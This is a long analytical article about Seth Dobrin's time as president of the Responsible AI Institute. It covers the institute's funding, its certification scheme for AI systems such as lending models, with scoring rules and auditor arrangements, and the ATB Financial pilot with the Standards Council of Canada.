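# Seth Dobrin as president of the Responsible AI Institute

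## Dobrin's appointment and the institute's business

Seth Dobrin, a technology executive trained as a geneticist, was IBM's first global chief AI officer. On 9 November 2022 he became president of the Responsible AI Institute, a non-profit in Austin, Texas, and joined its board of directors. The institute was building a certification that would let a company show outsiders that a particular AI system, such as one that decides who gets a loan, met written requirements for responsible AI. Responsible AI means designing, building and using AI so that it is fair, safe, explainable and accountable to the people it affects.

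The job was largely commercial. Ashley Casovan stayed on as executive director, and the Responsible AI Institute (2022) announced that Dobrin would work with industry, find out what businesses needed and speed up their adoption of the certification. Casovan expected the appointment to widen the institute's market reach. Dobrin wanted its assessments and certification to become "the de facto standard", a big ambition for an organisation that reported eleven employees on its tax return for the year.

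Dobrin had a doctorate in genetics from Arizona State University and had worked in medical research before moving into data and digital strategy at Monsanto, the seed company. At IBM he was chief data officer of a software division and then ran AI strategy for the whole company until 2022. He had been on the institute's board of advisors since April 2021, according to AI Business' *Former IBM AI Chief on New Nonprofit Role, Responsible AI Outlook*, an interview from December 2022. The Responsible AI Institute (2021) announced his advisory role in May 2021 and also named advisers from EY, Microsoft and American Express.

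### From AI Global to the Responsible AI Institute

The institute began as AI Global and changed its name in 2021. *AI Global Launches Responsible AI Certification Beta, Announces Rebranding* announced the new name and a trial version of the institute's certification. More than 200 specialists in policy, law, auditing and data science had helped turn the OECD's five AI principles, which are broad commitments by governments, into a form assessors could apply. American Express, the health insurer Anthem, Deloitte and EY were among the companies that helped design and pilot the certification. The announcement named Dobrin, who was still at IBM, as a partner and board adviser.

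The institute names five founders: the University of Texas at Austin, the financial services company USAA, Anthem, the AI software company CognitiveScale and the Saxena Foundation. CognitiveScale and the Saxena Foundation are both connected to Manoj Saxena, the institute's chairman and formerly the first general manager of IBM Watson. Saxena founded CognitiveScale, according to AI Speakers Agency's *Manoj Saxena*.

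The institute's founding year is less clear. When it announced Dobrin's appointment, the institute said it was founded in 2017. Eleven months later it gave the year as 2016 (Responsible AI Institute, 2023), and it has used that year since. Its tax returns list 2019, presumably when the legal entity was formed.

Those returns are also the best guide to how the institute makes its money. Siviq, a website that republishes the returns of US non-profits, has the one for the year to August 2022, just before Dobrin arrived. It shows that the institute spent $1,341,936 against revenue of $1,163,338, and that its net assets fell from $189,700 to $11,102, leaving it close to running out of money. The November announcement did not mention this, but it makes the emphasis on market reach easier to understand.

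The next two returns, also on Siviq, show a different mix of income:

| Year to August | Membership dues | Service contracts | Total revenue | Dues as share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $325,350 | $836,623 | $1,163,338 | 28% |
| 2023 | $911,570 | $133,471 | $1,137,119 | 80% |
| 2024 | $1,548,984 | $112,042 | $1,743,850 | 89% |

Dues nearly tripled in Dobrin's first year, but he may not deserve all the credit. Total revenue hardly changed, and revenue from service contracts fell by about as much as dues rose. Perhaps the same companies' payments were recorded as dues instead of service contracts. The following year's growth is harder to explain this way. By 2024 the institute depended on its members for funding, and most of them were companies that build, sell, buy or advise on AI.

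### Who does what in certification

A safety mark on a desk lamp involves three kinds of organisation. The scheme owner defines what a safe lamp is, including how hot the shade may get and how firmly the cord must hold when a child pulls on it. It also decides how many lamps to test, how long a certificate lasts and who may print the mark, but it usually tests no lamps itself. A certification body, which is a separate firm, takes samples from the manufacturer (the applicant), tests them and grants or refuses the certificate. An accreditation body, usually a national one such as the Standards Council of Canada, oversees the certification body and checks that the testers are competent and have no stake in the result.

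The separation matters because the applicant pays. A manufacturer would pay more for an easier test, and a scheme owner that also issued certificates would have a reason to offer one. With the work split, at least two organisations would have to lower their standards before a bad lamp was certified.

The institute planned to be the scheme owner, with outside auditors as the certification bodies and a company with an AI system as the applicant. Dobrin told AI Business that a pilot on automated lending was finishing in Canada, and that a pilot audit with a potential auditor and the standards body was still to come.

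A certificate can cover a product or the procedures its maker uses to catch faults. For AI, the international standard for the second kind is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, a year after Dobrin's appointment. Auditors check how an organisation manages AI, including whether somebody is responsible for each risk, whether staff keep records, and whether they correct problems. They don't certify each model, so a bank could pass even if one of its lending models treats women unfairly.

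The institute aimed to certify the AI system itself, which closes that gap but creates others. A certificate covers one model in one use, so it doesn't cover the next model the bank builds, and it can become outdated when engineers retrain the first. The institute also had assessments for organisations, but its certification was for AI systems, which made it much closer to certifying a product such as a lamp.

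### From audits to self-assessment

By December 2022 the institute had new members, including Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud computing company, the consultancy Boston Consulting Group (BCG), and smaller firms such as CalypsoAI, which sells automated testing of AI. The institute had been concentrating on audits, but Dobrin said that few organisations were ready for one. Over the previous few months it had therefore begun letting companies use the assessment written for a certification audit to assess themselves, or have a second party check their work.

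The diagnosis is believable, because an auditor needs documents, test results and a named person who answers for the system, and plenty of companies had none of these for AI. In a later DataIQ profile, *Seth Dobrin’s path to power*, Dobrin called the state of data management in most organisations "disappointingly low". A company that cannot pass an audit can still learn a lot from going through the auditor's questions, and a demanding certificate offers no protection if no company applies for it. A self-assessment is also much easier to sell to a prospective member than an audit the company expects to fail.

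Dobrin compared the new arrangement to SOC 2, the reports that software companies show customers to prove that they look after data properly. Companies prepare for SOC 2 with internal checks, and many hire a consultant to find the gaps, but the report itself requires an independent accountant to examine the evidence and sign an opinion. The comparison therefore fits if a company uses the institute's self-assessment to prepare for an audit, but not if it skips the audit and shows customers the self-assessment result.

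The lower the level of review a company settles for, the more its customers lose. In a third-party audit, an outsider with no stake in the result asks for the evidence behind each claim. If the company says it tested a lending model for bias, the auditor asks to see the test, the data and the date. If the auditor is accredited, someone also checks the auditor's work, and a certificate can be withdrawn.

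In a second-party check, an outsider still examines the evidence but has a stake in the result. A customer checking a supplier may be very strict, but only about what could hurt the customer. A bank buying a lending model, for example, worries about fines and bad loans before it worries about the people the model turns down. A consultant paid by the company would like to be hired again, and may have helped build the controls under review. Second-party checkers normally work without accreditation or the supervision that comes with it.

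In a self-assessment, nobody outside the company sees the evidence. The people answering the questions may have built the system, and even if they are honest, they will tend to overlook whatever they overlooked in the design. The questions are the same as those in the audit, which is useful to the company but can mislead everyone else, because "We completed the Responsible AI Institute's assessment" sounds much the same whoever did the checking.

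The institute later reversed its pitch. In its 2026 offer, *From AI Ambition to AI Assurance*, it invites companies to replace self-attestation with independent assurance, in the form of badges that the institute itself awards.

### Overlapping interests

Members pay the institute and may also want its certificate. Anthem was a founder, a charter member and a pilot company for the trial version. ATB Financial, the Canadian bank that hosted the later trial, was on the institute's published list of members by October 2023. This is not improper in itself, since industry bodies often write standards, and companies that run AI systems know things about them that outsiders do not.

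The usual protection is the split described above, because the auditor, not the institute, would decide who passes. This works reasonably well against a member buying a certificate. It does less about the less obvious risk that a scheme owner funded by dues will write requirements its members can easily meet. It also works only where there is an auditor, so losing it is another drawback of moving to self-assessment. The 2026 badges raise the problem again, because the institute both sets the controls and confirms that a company has met them.

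Creativity4Better's *Dr. Seth Dobrin*, a conference biography, describes Dobrin as simultaneously president of the institute, chief executive of Trustwise and founder of Qantm AI, a strategy consultancy. Trustwise, an AI safety company that Saxena founded, sells software to cut the risks and running costs of generative AI, so its natural customers are the companies the institute wanted as members.

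DataIQ also lists Dobrin as chief executive of Trustwise, but there is less evidence that Dobrin held that post while president of the institute. The journalist Romanita Oprea, in *Artificial Intelligence is not magic*, introduced Dobrin with the same three titles, but her wording is so close to the biography's that both probably come from one text. Neither gives dates. Any overlap must have fallen between November 2022, when the presidency began, and June 2024, when Trustwise announced its formal launch with Saxena as chief executive.

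The tax returns show a firmer link between the two organisations. In the year to August 2023 the institute paid Trustwise $14,400 for programme services and declared the payment as a transaction with an interested party, Saxena. The payment was a little over 1% of the institute's spending, too small to suggest that the institute was channelling money to Trustwise. The institute also disclosed that its secretary and operations director worked for Saxena as an executive assistant and for several organisations he owned. It had a conflict-of-interest policy and reported that it regularly reviewed possible conflicts.

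The more serious worry is that a company that finds a gap in its self-assessment will want advice on how to fill it, and the institute's president may have been running a business at the time that sold one of the solutions. No evidence has come to light that Dobrin or Saxena steered members to Trustwise, but an organisation that offers independent judgement should want to avoid situations in which it has to say so.

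### The end of the presidency

No reliable source gives the date Dobrin's presidency ended. It lasted into 2023, since a podcast biography from LRN, an ethics and compliance company, calls him president and mentions conferences he spoke at that year. On 12 October 2023 the institute announced that Var Shankar, a lawyer who had led its policy and delivery team, would replace Casovan as executive director. The announcement does not mention Dobrin. A later Creativity4Better biography refers to the presidency in the past tense, but it has no date either.

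The institute's tax returns do not settle the matter. The return for the year to August 2023 listed Saxena as "President and Director" and omitted Dobrin. However, it named only three people while counting six voting board members, so the list was incomplete. The following year's return, as shown on Siviq, reported that the institute paid Dobrin $121,223 and listed him as "Executive Director", a title that its press releases gave to Casovan and Shankar. It also appears to mark him as a former officer. If that mark is right, Dobrin had left the post by August 2024 at the latest. The return from before Dobrin came also listed Saxena as president. Most likely, Saxena was legally president throughout and Dobrin's presidency was an executive title.

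That would also explain why the institute seems never to have announced a successor as president. Shankar ran it as executive director until May 2024, when the Responsible AI Institute (2024) appointed Jeff Easley, formerly of Goldman Sachs, USAA and PwC, as general manager. Saxena remained chairman, and by May 2026 AI Magazine's *Top 10* (2026) listed him as chief executive.

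## How the institute's certification scheme scored an AI system

Dobrin inherited a finished set of certification rules, which the Responsible AI Institute had published in two documents in June 2022. *The Responsible AI Certification Program White Paper* (2022) is an overview for companies and regulators, and *The Responsible AI Certification Program Guidebook* (2022) contains the procedures. The institute started with automated lending and planned versions for debt collection, procurement, human resources, access to health care and skin imaging.

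### From a list of harms to a report

Before any auditor arrived, the institute's staff listed the ways an AI system could hurt people in each use and checked the list with lawyers, engineers, civil society groups and people who had worked in the field. One harm on the lending list was that an opaque system makes it harder for customers to notice a mistake in the size or price of their loan. A lending assessment therefore needs questions about how the bank explains its decisions and whether customers can challenge them.

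The institute then adapted its general questions to the particular use and set them out in a scheme guide and an audit guide, according to its 2022 post about a certification pilot. It adapted them again for each applicant, adding questions or dropping any that did not apply. This is sensible because AI systems differ a lot, but two systems with the same mark may have been assessed on different questions.

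The company next answered screening questions about whether it could supply all the documents the auditor needed. A company that could not went no further. That rule alone would probably have stopped many of the companies Dobrin later described as unready for an audit. Answers to a few filtering questions, such as which industry the system worked in, then determined which questions the audit would include. The auditor asked all of these and wanted a document to support every answer.

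At the end, the company received a report with its score in each area, its strengths and weaknesses, and advice on how to improve. The institute expected the whole process to take up to 90 days once the company handed over its documents.

### What the questions covered

The standard assessment had 89 questions. The institute sorted them into six dimensions and 20 sub-dimensions:

| Dimension | Sub-dimensions | Example of a question area |
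|---|---|---|
| System operations | Scope and function; human in the loop; fitness for purpose; data relevance and representativeness; data quality | How much part staff take in the system's decisions |
| Explainability and interpretability | Communication about the outcome; notification; recourse; understanding the system's decisions | Whether people can appeal a decision |
| Accountability | Organisational governance; team governance | Whether someone independent reviews the system |
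| Consumer protection | Transparency to users and data subjects; harms to individuals; protections | How the company protects sensitive personal data |
| Bias and fairness | Bias impacts; bias training; bias testing | Whether the team keeps testing for several types of bias |
| Robustness | Data drift; acceptance testing; contingency planning | What the company does when new data makes the system less accurate |

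The institute left the questions out of the public guidebook, so outsiders can see the topics and the points but not what separates a good answer from an excellent one. Auditors would have had more guidance, because each question came with indicators and evidence requirements. Some of the guidebook's definitions are also confusing. It explains "data relevance and representativeness" as how widely a company uses the system and how many people it affects, which has little to do with whether the data are relevant or representative.

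A bigger problem is that much of the assessment measured what the company did, not how its system behaved. In the bias dimension, auditors considered whether the company had done research, hired people with relevant expertise, trained the system's users and offered opportunities to workers the system displaced. They also looked at how the team tested for bias. But the published descriptions set no limit on how much more often a lending model may reject women than equally creditworthy men.

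The reason is that fairness has several competing definitions, and a single numerical limit would suit some uses badly. But the certificate was supposed to give information about a particular system, and a bank could earn many of its bias points without showing that its model treated people fairly.

### How the answers became a level

The auditor gave most answers 0 points ("Needs Improvement"), 1 ("Satisfactory"), 3 ("Good") or 5 ("Excellent"). For each dimension, the auditor added up the points and divided them by the maximum available. A system had to reach at least 50% in every dimension. If it did, its points across all six dimensions, as a share of the total available, determined its level:

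| Total score | Level |
|---|---|
| 50–59.9% | Certified |
| 60–69.9% | Silver |
| 70–79.9% | Gold |
| 80% or more | Platinum |

The names of the grades are misleading. A company whose answers were all "Satisfactory" would earn one point out of five for each, or 20%, and fail in all six dimensions. A company whose answers were all "Good" would score 60%, which is Silver. If the answers were a mix of the two, at least three-quarters of those in each dimension would have to be "Good" for the system to pass.

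The guidebook set no minimum for any single question or sub-dimension, so excellent answers could make up for terrible ones. A system rated "Excellent" on questions worth half the points in each dimension, and given zero on the rest, would reach 50% and get a certificate.

The 50% floor did prevent one dimension from making up for failure in another. Suppose that each dimension has ten questions and therefore 50 points. A lending system scores 45 in five dimensions but only 24 in bias and fairness:

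| | Other five dimensions | Bias and fairness | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First score | 45 of 50 each (90%) | 24 of 50 (48%) | 249 of 300 (83%) | No certificate |
| One more point | 45 of 50 each (90%) | 25 of 50 (50%) | 250 of 300 (83%) | Platinum |

Raising one answer from "Needs Improvement" to "Satisfactory" could add the extra point. The system would then skip three levels, going from failure to the top mark, though it was barely fairer than before.

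The floor only rules out scores below 50%. A system with a mediocre bias score above that can still reach Platinum if its other scores are high enough. A customer could not tell this from the Platinum logo, because the detailed scores went to the company and the guidebook did not require it to publish them. The institute could have fixed this by raising the floor with each level, for example to 70% in every dimension for Platinum, or by printing the six scores next to the logo.

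The example also shows that the certification level could depend on how the institute adapted the questions. If the institute had decided that one of the bias questions on which the system scored zero did not apply, the bias score would have been 24 out of 45, or 53%, and the same system would have won Platinum.

Companies that went beyond what the institute reasonably expected could raise a system's score further through bonus questions. These counted only once the system had passed, and they could raise its rating from Gold to Platinum.

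### Auditors, disputes and renewals

The applicant hired the auditor. The institute trained and accredited auditors itself, without a separate accreditation body. Under its guidebook, auditors mainly had to complete the institute's courses, which covered the documents to request, how to score them and the scheme's procedures. The guidebook had no rule against a firm auditing a client it also advised. The institute was seeking recognition from the Standards Council of Canada, which might have led to stricter requirements.

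*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), a proposal for grading audits of AI agents, notes that the applicant pays for most third-party audits of algorithms. It ranks these audits above reviews by the company's own staff but below audits in which someone else appoints and pays the auditor, and the auditor has an enforceable right to see the evidence.

A company that disagreed with its result could submit one dispute per audit to the firm that had given the score. The firm had 120 days to decide, and if it missed the deadline, the company won automatically. If the two sides could not resolve the dispute, the institute settled it using the same documents.

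The deadline protected applicants from an auditor who ignored them, but it also let an auditor who wanted to keep a client change a result simply by doing nothing for four months. Sending late disputes to the institute would have been safer. Only the company could object to a score, so the process did not help anyone who thought a score was too high, such as a borrower whom the system had wrongly rejected.

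Certified systems needed a new audit every year, usually by the same firm and with an emphasis on the weaknesses it had found before. The new score replaced the old one, so a system could lose its level. If a system failed the audit, the institute suspended its certificate for at least six months before the company could try again. The company could not change auditors during the suspension, which made it harder to seek out a lenient one.

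A bank could still choose a lenient auditor at the start. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose standard contract terms to prevent this, along with compulsory disclosure of financial ties. They also want research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Their proposals are for developers of the most capable AI systems, but a bank has the same reason to prefer a lenient auditor.

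A year is also a long time between audits of software. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks, and recommend new reviews after major changes. Lending models usually change more slowly than chatbots, but the guidebook did not require a new audit when a company retrained its model. A bank could retrain its model in the second month and display the logo for the rest of the year. Between audits, the guidebook allowed suspension only if a government regulator clearly linked the system to illegal or harmful activity.

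A company that put the certification logo on its website had to describe the certified system and explain that the certificate did not cover the whole organisation. If a company used the logo without passing, the institute would ask it to stop, first privately and then publicly. CSIRO's *RAI Certification*, a guide from Australia's national science agency that mentions the institute's programme, lists forgery among the drawbacks of such certificates. The institute's guidebook did not provide for a public register of certified systems, which would have made forgery easier to spot.

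The institute planned to update the scheme's questions every six months by comparing them with new laws and research. It would test a proposed change on a company's real system without telling the company, then reveal the change and ask what the company thought. If the response was negative, the institute would drop or rework the change.

It was reasonable to ask companies whether a question was clear, but the guidebook did not distinguish between a company that found a question confusing and one that found it too hard. A council of the institute's executive director and 10 to 15 experts from industry, universities and civil society had to approve all changes, but a demanding question might never reach the council. This was a risky way to set standards because the institute depended on companies for its income.

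### Alignment with laws and standards

The institute based the scheme on the OECD's AI principles and drew on 17 other documents. For lending, the most practical were the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's guidance on model risk and the Canadian banking regulator's guidance on technology risk. Banks already had to manage the risk that a faulty model would lead to bad decisions, so the institute could build on their existing work.

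Several of the other rules were still drafts in June 2022, including ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from the US standards agency NIST. The institute also designed its scheme to align with the EU's proposed AI Act. The white paper seems to have swapped its descriptions of the draft ISO standard and a set of ethical principles from IEEE, an engineers' association, so it is hard to tell what the institute took from the ISO draft.

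The institute described its framework as "informed by" some of these documents and said it "incorporates elements" from others. Its staff had therefore used some of the documents' ideas, but a certified system did not necessarily meet their requirements. The white paper nevertheless promised senior executives confidence that their products were "legally compliant" and told regulators that the certificate "enables compliance with established regulations".

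The scoring cannot support those promises, because good answers make up for bad ones. If the law requires a lender to tell rejected applicants why it turned them down, a lender that fails to do so could score zero on that question and still earn Platinum. A points system like this can measure a company's progress, but it cannot show that the company has met every legal requirement.

Another drawback of matching a draft is that the final version may differ. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) describes a similar case, the AI Assessment Catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. Fraunhofer wrote its detailed criteria for AI systems with the EU's AI Act in mind but finished before the law was final. Meeting those criteria therefore cannot prove compliance by itself, and the same is true of the institute's 2022 scheme.

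The finished ISO standard has 38 controls, and certificates are typically valid for three years with yearly checks, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026). But *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) stresses that such a certificate does not show that any particular system is lawful.

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, but its conformity assessment duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. In 2026, lawmakers agreed to delay the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. These dates come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026.

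Missing standards were one reason for the delay. Under the Act, regulators presume that a company meets a legal requirement if it follows the matching harmonised standard. A harmonised standard is one that European standards bodies wrote at the EU's request and the EU listed in its official journal. By October 2026 only one was out, on quality management for organisations that provide AI systems. Neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor the institute's scheme gives a company this presumption. The Act also does not guarantee a market for outside auditors, since it does not require independent external audits of all AI systems, as *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) points out.

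### When a certificate helps buyers

Certificates are most useful when sellers know things that buyers cannot easily find out. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of hidden quality. Outsiders can detect some qualities, such as bias in a lending model, only by observing many cases. A rejected applicant sees only one decision and cannot tell whether the bank treats a whole group worse. Other qualities are invisible from outside, such as how thoroughly the bank tested the model before using it. Buyers can learn about both kinds from an accurate certificate.

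A certificate can also mislead the people who rely on it in two ways. An applicant may get it without meeting the criteria, for example if a bank submits a false record of its bias tests. Or an applicant may meet the criteria without achieving their purpose, for example if a bank trains all its staff about bias but keeps using a biased model.

Cihon and colleagues cite studies of ISO 14001, the standard for environmental management, which found that certification was associated with environmental management practices, and those practices with better environmental performance. They list the certification scheme of the institute, then called AI Global, among those still in development. The institute cited their paper as evidence that certification is needed.

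The scheme met some of the paper's conditions through outside audits and yearly renewals, but did less well on the recommendation that assessors collect their own evidence and not rely only on the applicant's documents. The institute trained auditors to score the documents that companies submitted. The guidebook did not require them to run the lending model and check its decisions, so an auditor could confirm that a bank had a bias report without finding out whether the report was right.

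In other respects the institute was ahead of much of the field, because its scheme had written scoring rules and outside auditors. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of published work on AI system audits, found that most of the audits lacked an external, independent auditor and that fewer than 5% of the studies referred to an established standard or certification. More than two-thirds of the audits were only concepts or proposals, so these findings reflect research more than what auditors do in practice.

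It is less clear whether buyers pay attention to such marks. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) reports one experiment in which labels increased users' trust in AI and another that found no evidence of this. Companies have little commercial reason to pay for labels that do not affect trust, but if labels do affect it, their accuracy matters a great deal.

An audit can follow all the rules and still fail to achieve its purpose. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) examines software that US crime laboratories use to analyse DNA samples, which often contain DNA from several people. Laboratories must test the software before using it in criminal cases, and a published standard describes how. The paper compares five public reports of such tests with both the standard's formal requirements and its goals.

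All five reports could count as compliant, but all fell short of the standard's goals. The standard's writers wanted laboratories to find out where the software failed and stop using it for those samples. The reports described errors without calling them failures, and set no limits on which samples the software could be used for. They also left out details that an outsider would need to check their claims. Jin and colleagues blame the wording of the standard, including undefined terms and requirements that laboratories merely "address" or "consider" an issue. Judges may treat compliance as a sign that the evidence is reliable, and one US court counted it in favour of admitting the software's results.

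Five reports are a small sample. The laboratories were also testing software for their own use, whereas the institute wanted outside auditors. But the finding applies to any scheme whose requirements are vague enough to satisfy with paperwork. The institute's evidence requirements may have been precise enough to avoid this problem. Without the questions, a buyer could not check and would have to trust the auditor to distinguish "Satisfactory" from "Good".

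## The trial at ATB Financial and what followed

The institute's scheme had its most public test at ATB Financial, a bank in Alberta with nearly 800,000 customers. The test was part of a larger pilot by the Standards Council of Canada (SCC), the national accreditation body. The institute announced the pilot on 26 May 2022 in *RAI Institute and Standards Council of Canada Launch First AI Certification Pilot* (2022), more than five months before Dobrin became president.

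SCC was mainly interested in ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for how an organisation manages AI, which was still a draft. It wanted to learn how auditors would apply the standard before accrediting any to do so. *SCC Launches Accreditation Pilot for AI Management Systems*, an SCC statement that the Responsible AI Institute reposted, said the accounting firm EY would check one company against the draft. The institute's scheme was an addition to that check.

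The pilot therefore contained two separate assessments of the same bank, which the Standards Council of Canada's *AI accreditation pilot lessons learned report* (2024) describes:

| | Management of AI | One AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Assessor | EY | The institute, with help from Fairly AI |
| Requirements | Draft ISO/IEC 42001 | The institute's certification scheme |
| What they assessed | How ATB manages its AI | A tool that suggests conversation topics to staff |
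| Help for ATB during the pilot | EY guided ATB towards compliance | The institute could not coach ATB |
| Main result | A better risk-mitigation score on a government questionnaire | A provisional certificate |

### EY's assessment of the bank

ATB began by completing the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a Canadian government questionnaire that scores an algorithm on its intended use, its risks and what the organisation does to reduce them. EY then turned the draft standard into a list of specific controls and records, and compared it with what ATB already did. ATB used the results to improve its practices, went through the assessment and completed the questionnaire again, this time with a higher risk-mitigation score.

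SCC saw this as a potential link between certification and better handling of AI risks, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim. Only one organisation took part, and there was no comparison group. The score may have risen because of EY's advice, because ATB's staff knew the questionnaire better the second time, or because the bank was improving anyway. SCC's public report doesn't give the size of the increase and refers readers to a fuller report, available on request.

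Some improvement was also to be expected, because a company that adds controls will usually score higher on a questionnaire that gives credit for them, whether or not its customers are better off. A stronger test would be to recruit several companies, assess half of them a year before the others, and check whether the first group had fewer errors or complaints. In any case, the questionnaire measured EY's part of the pilot, so the higher score is not evidence that the institute's scheme works.

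The hardest practical problem that EY and ATB ran into was making sure that ATB had a complete list of its AI. Teams outside the usual technical departments build models, staff use open-source tools, and suppliers put AI into ordinary business software. An auditor can only check how a company manages the systems the company knows about, and a bank with excellent controls for 50 models could have none for ten others it has missed.

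People also disagreed about what words such as "organization" and "bias" covered. EY and ATB passed this on to the standard's writers, who could not work it into the final text. Nobody was sure how an auditor should treat a company that manages its older AI well and its generative AI badly. EY, which hoped to sell ISO assessments, also found that accountants' professional rules may get in the way of them.

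### The institute's assessment of one system

The system, Next Best Conversation, suggested topics for ATB's staff to raise with customers. According to SCC, ATB chose it for the pilot because it affected customers directly and carried ethical and reputational risks.

The Responsible AI Institute's *Responsible AI Certification Scheme Successfully Piloted with SCC, ATB and FAIRLY AI* describes three steps. In the first, calibration, the institute's staff used ATB's documents and expert advice to adapt the scheme to the system.

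In the evidence review, ATB answered the questions and sent supporting documents. The institute's staff asked for more where an answer was unclear or unsupported. Fairly AI, which sells software for managing AI risks, helped test controls that required extra expertise. After a final deadline for documents, the staff scored the evidence they had and gave the system a provisional certificate.

The value of that certificate is hard to judge because the institute's account includes no scores, no level, and no explanation of what ATB had to do to turn a provisional certificate into a full one. The 2022 guidebook did not include a provisional certificate.

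The pass mark is also unclear. Some requirements did not apply to Next Best Conversation, and the required scores were different because it was what the Standards Council of Canada (SCC) called a "low-risk, low agency AI system". The scores were presumably lower, but SCC does not say by how much. A tool that suggests topics can reasonably be held to a lower standard than one that refuses loans, but customers can learn very little from a certificate if the pass mark is unpublished. The institute did the calibration, so it presumably set the mark as well.

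The institute removed or changed about five of roughly 100 questions after the trial. That suggests a well-prepared bank could understand most of the questions and find documents to answer them. To show that the questions could separate a good system from a bad one, the institute would have needed to assess some systems with known faults and see whether they failed.

ATB also found it hard to tell which requirements applied to the organisation and which to the system. This is unsurprising, since the scheme covered organisational maturity as well as the system, and many of its questions were about what the company did.

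### Why the pilot did not test lending

In spring 2023, Cybersecurity Law Report's *First Independent Certification of Responsible AI Launches* described a pilot in which EY was using the institute's assessment to check ATB's automated lending. Alyssa Lefaivre Škopac, the institute's director of partnerships, told the reporter that the pilot was still going on.

SCC's final report contradicts both parts of that description. EY used the draft ISO standard, and the system the institute assessed did not make lending decisions.

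In its June 2022 white paper, the Responsible AI Institute said it had spent a year adapting the scheme to automated lending with an unnamed financial institution, which had since expanded its checks on models to cover responsible AI. That institution may have been ATB, whose two main contributors to the SCC pilot ran model risk management and AI governance. The plan may have changed, or the institute's staff may have treated the lending work and the SCC pilot as one project.

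The pilot tested the general questions and the method of adapting them, but not the lending certification, the first one the institute had developed. It therefore could not show whether the lending questions would identify a bank that rejected women unfairly or failed to explain its refusals.

The choice of system looks even odder given Dobrin's own advice. In a spring 2023 interview with American Banker, *Should banks put a pause on their AI projects?*, he said that an external auditor could certify automated lending. For marketing systems, which he thought less likely to affect someone's health, wealth or livelihood, he recommended a self-assessment or a second-party check. A tool that suggests what to discuss with customers is much closer to marketing than to lending, so by his reasoning it hardly needed the certificate the bank received.

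### How independent the assessment was

The Responsible AI Institute wrote the scheme, adapted it to ATB's system and scored ATB's answers. In a 2022 post about the pilot, it described a process in which an accredited third-party auditor would perform the audit and give the client its result. The ATB trial had no formal auditor, and SCC suggested using trained assessors next time.

ATB was also a member of the institute, which had helped it build its responsible AI practice. The scheme gave points for such practices, so the institute was partly assessing its own work. The institute called ATB an ideal candidate because the bank was so well prepared. Choosing such a partner was reasonable for finding confusing questions, but it was a poor test of whether an organization could fail the assessment.

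SCC reported that the institute could not coach ATB or Fairly AI during the pilot. This safeguard stopped the institute from telling ATB how to earn more points. It did not undo the earlier help or give the institute a reason to be strict with a dues-paying member, so the assessment was a second-party check.

SCC noted that a certification body would normally only assess a company, not help it comply, but EY was freer to help the bank. EY's help was acceptable in an experiment designed to teach everyone involved how the process works, and so was the institute's double role. The problem is that the institute also issued a certificate at the end. Calling it provisional was fairer than calling it Gold, but a member still got a favourable result from an organisation it paid.

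EY also had a link to the institute through Cathy Cobey, the first person SCC lists among EY's contributors. She joined the institute's advisory board in 2021 and was announced together with Dobrin. EY was applying the ISO draft to ATB, and the institute had little to gain from the result. The link would have been a serious problem if EY had scored ATB under the institute's own scheme. It would have mattered more later, because the institute hoped EY would pay to use that scheme.

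SCC's list of main contributors from the institute names Ashley Casovan, Benjamin Faveri and Var Shankar, but not Dobrin. His absence from the list is only weak evidence that he wasn't involved. Casovan had led the work since before Dobrin arrived, Faveri was a policy analyst, and Shankar ran policy and delivery. A president with a commercial role could have found members, negotiated with partners or approved the budget without being listed among the people who did the assessment.

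Dobrin said in the American Banker interview that he was already chief executive of a company, not yet announced, that would sell guardrails for generative AI. American Banker introduced him as an adviser to the institute, but he appeared as its president in LRN's *What does responsible AI and machine learning look like for business leaders?*, recorded on 9 May 2023. He did not name the company, but the description fits Trustwise, and the timing makes it more likely that the two jobs overlapped.

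### The claim that the institute was "approved to certify"

Less than a month into the job, Dobrin made a much stronger claim about the institute's status. In an interview for RTInsights' *6Q4*, published on 2 December 2022, he said it was the only independent non-profit in its field "approved to certify against published standards". He was explaining how the institute differed from its for-profit competitors.

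No known approval supports this. In its June 2022 guidebook, the Responsible AI Institute said it was still going through SCC's accreditation process for scheme owners. The white paper from the same month described the lending certification as under review and said the American and British accreditation bodies would later examine it jointly. Outside firms would offer the certification once it was approved.

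*Piloting conformity assessment for responsible AI*, a post by SCC project manager MacCoon, described the institute's schemes as still "being developed" after both EY and ATB had joined the pilot. In spring 2023, Cybersecurity Law Report expected SCC to approve the scheme by the summer. In September 2024, SCC still called the scheme a draft and mentioned no approval.

The rest of the sentence has problems too. Approval of the scheme would not have made the institute a certification body, because outside auditors were to issue the certificates. ISO/IEC 42001, the most obvious candidate for the standard mentioned, came out a year later. The OECD's principles were public, but they are too broad to certify a company against.

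The published sentence was wrong on all the available evidence. RTInsights edited and condensed the interview, however, and may have removed a qualification. Dobrin may also have meant, correctly, that SCC had accepted the scheme for review or that the institute based its questions on published documents.

By May 2023 Dobrin was more careful. He told LRN that the institute's assessments were aligned with global standards, which is a fair description. A company can align its questions with a standard without anyone's permission, but approval means an outside body has checked the work, so buyers have good reason to care about the difference.

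### The 2023 launch

The certification "launched" in spring 2023, while Dobrin was president and before SCC had finished its pilot. According to Cybersecurity Law Report, the first versions covered lending, hiring and the detection of skin disease. At the time, the institute had 18 corporate members and five full-time staff.

Companies could use the assessment straight away for a self-assessment or a second-party check, but the independent certificate in the headline was not yet for sale because it needed SCC's approval. Once SCC had approved the scheme, EY and other firms that met the international standard for product certifiers could have licensed it.

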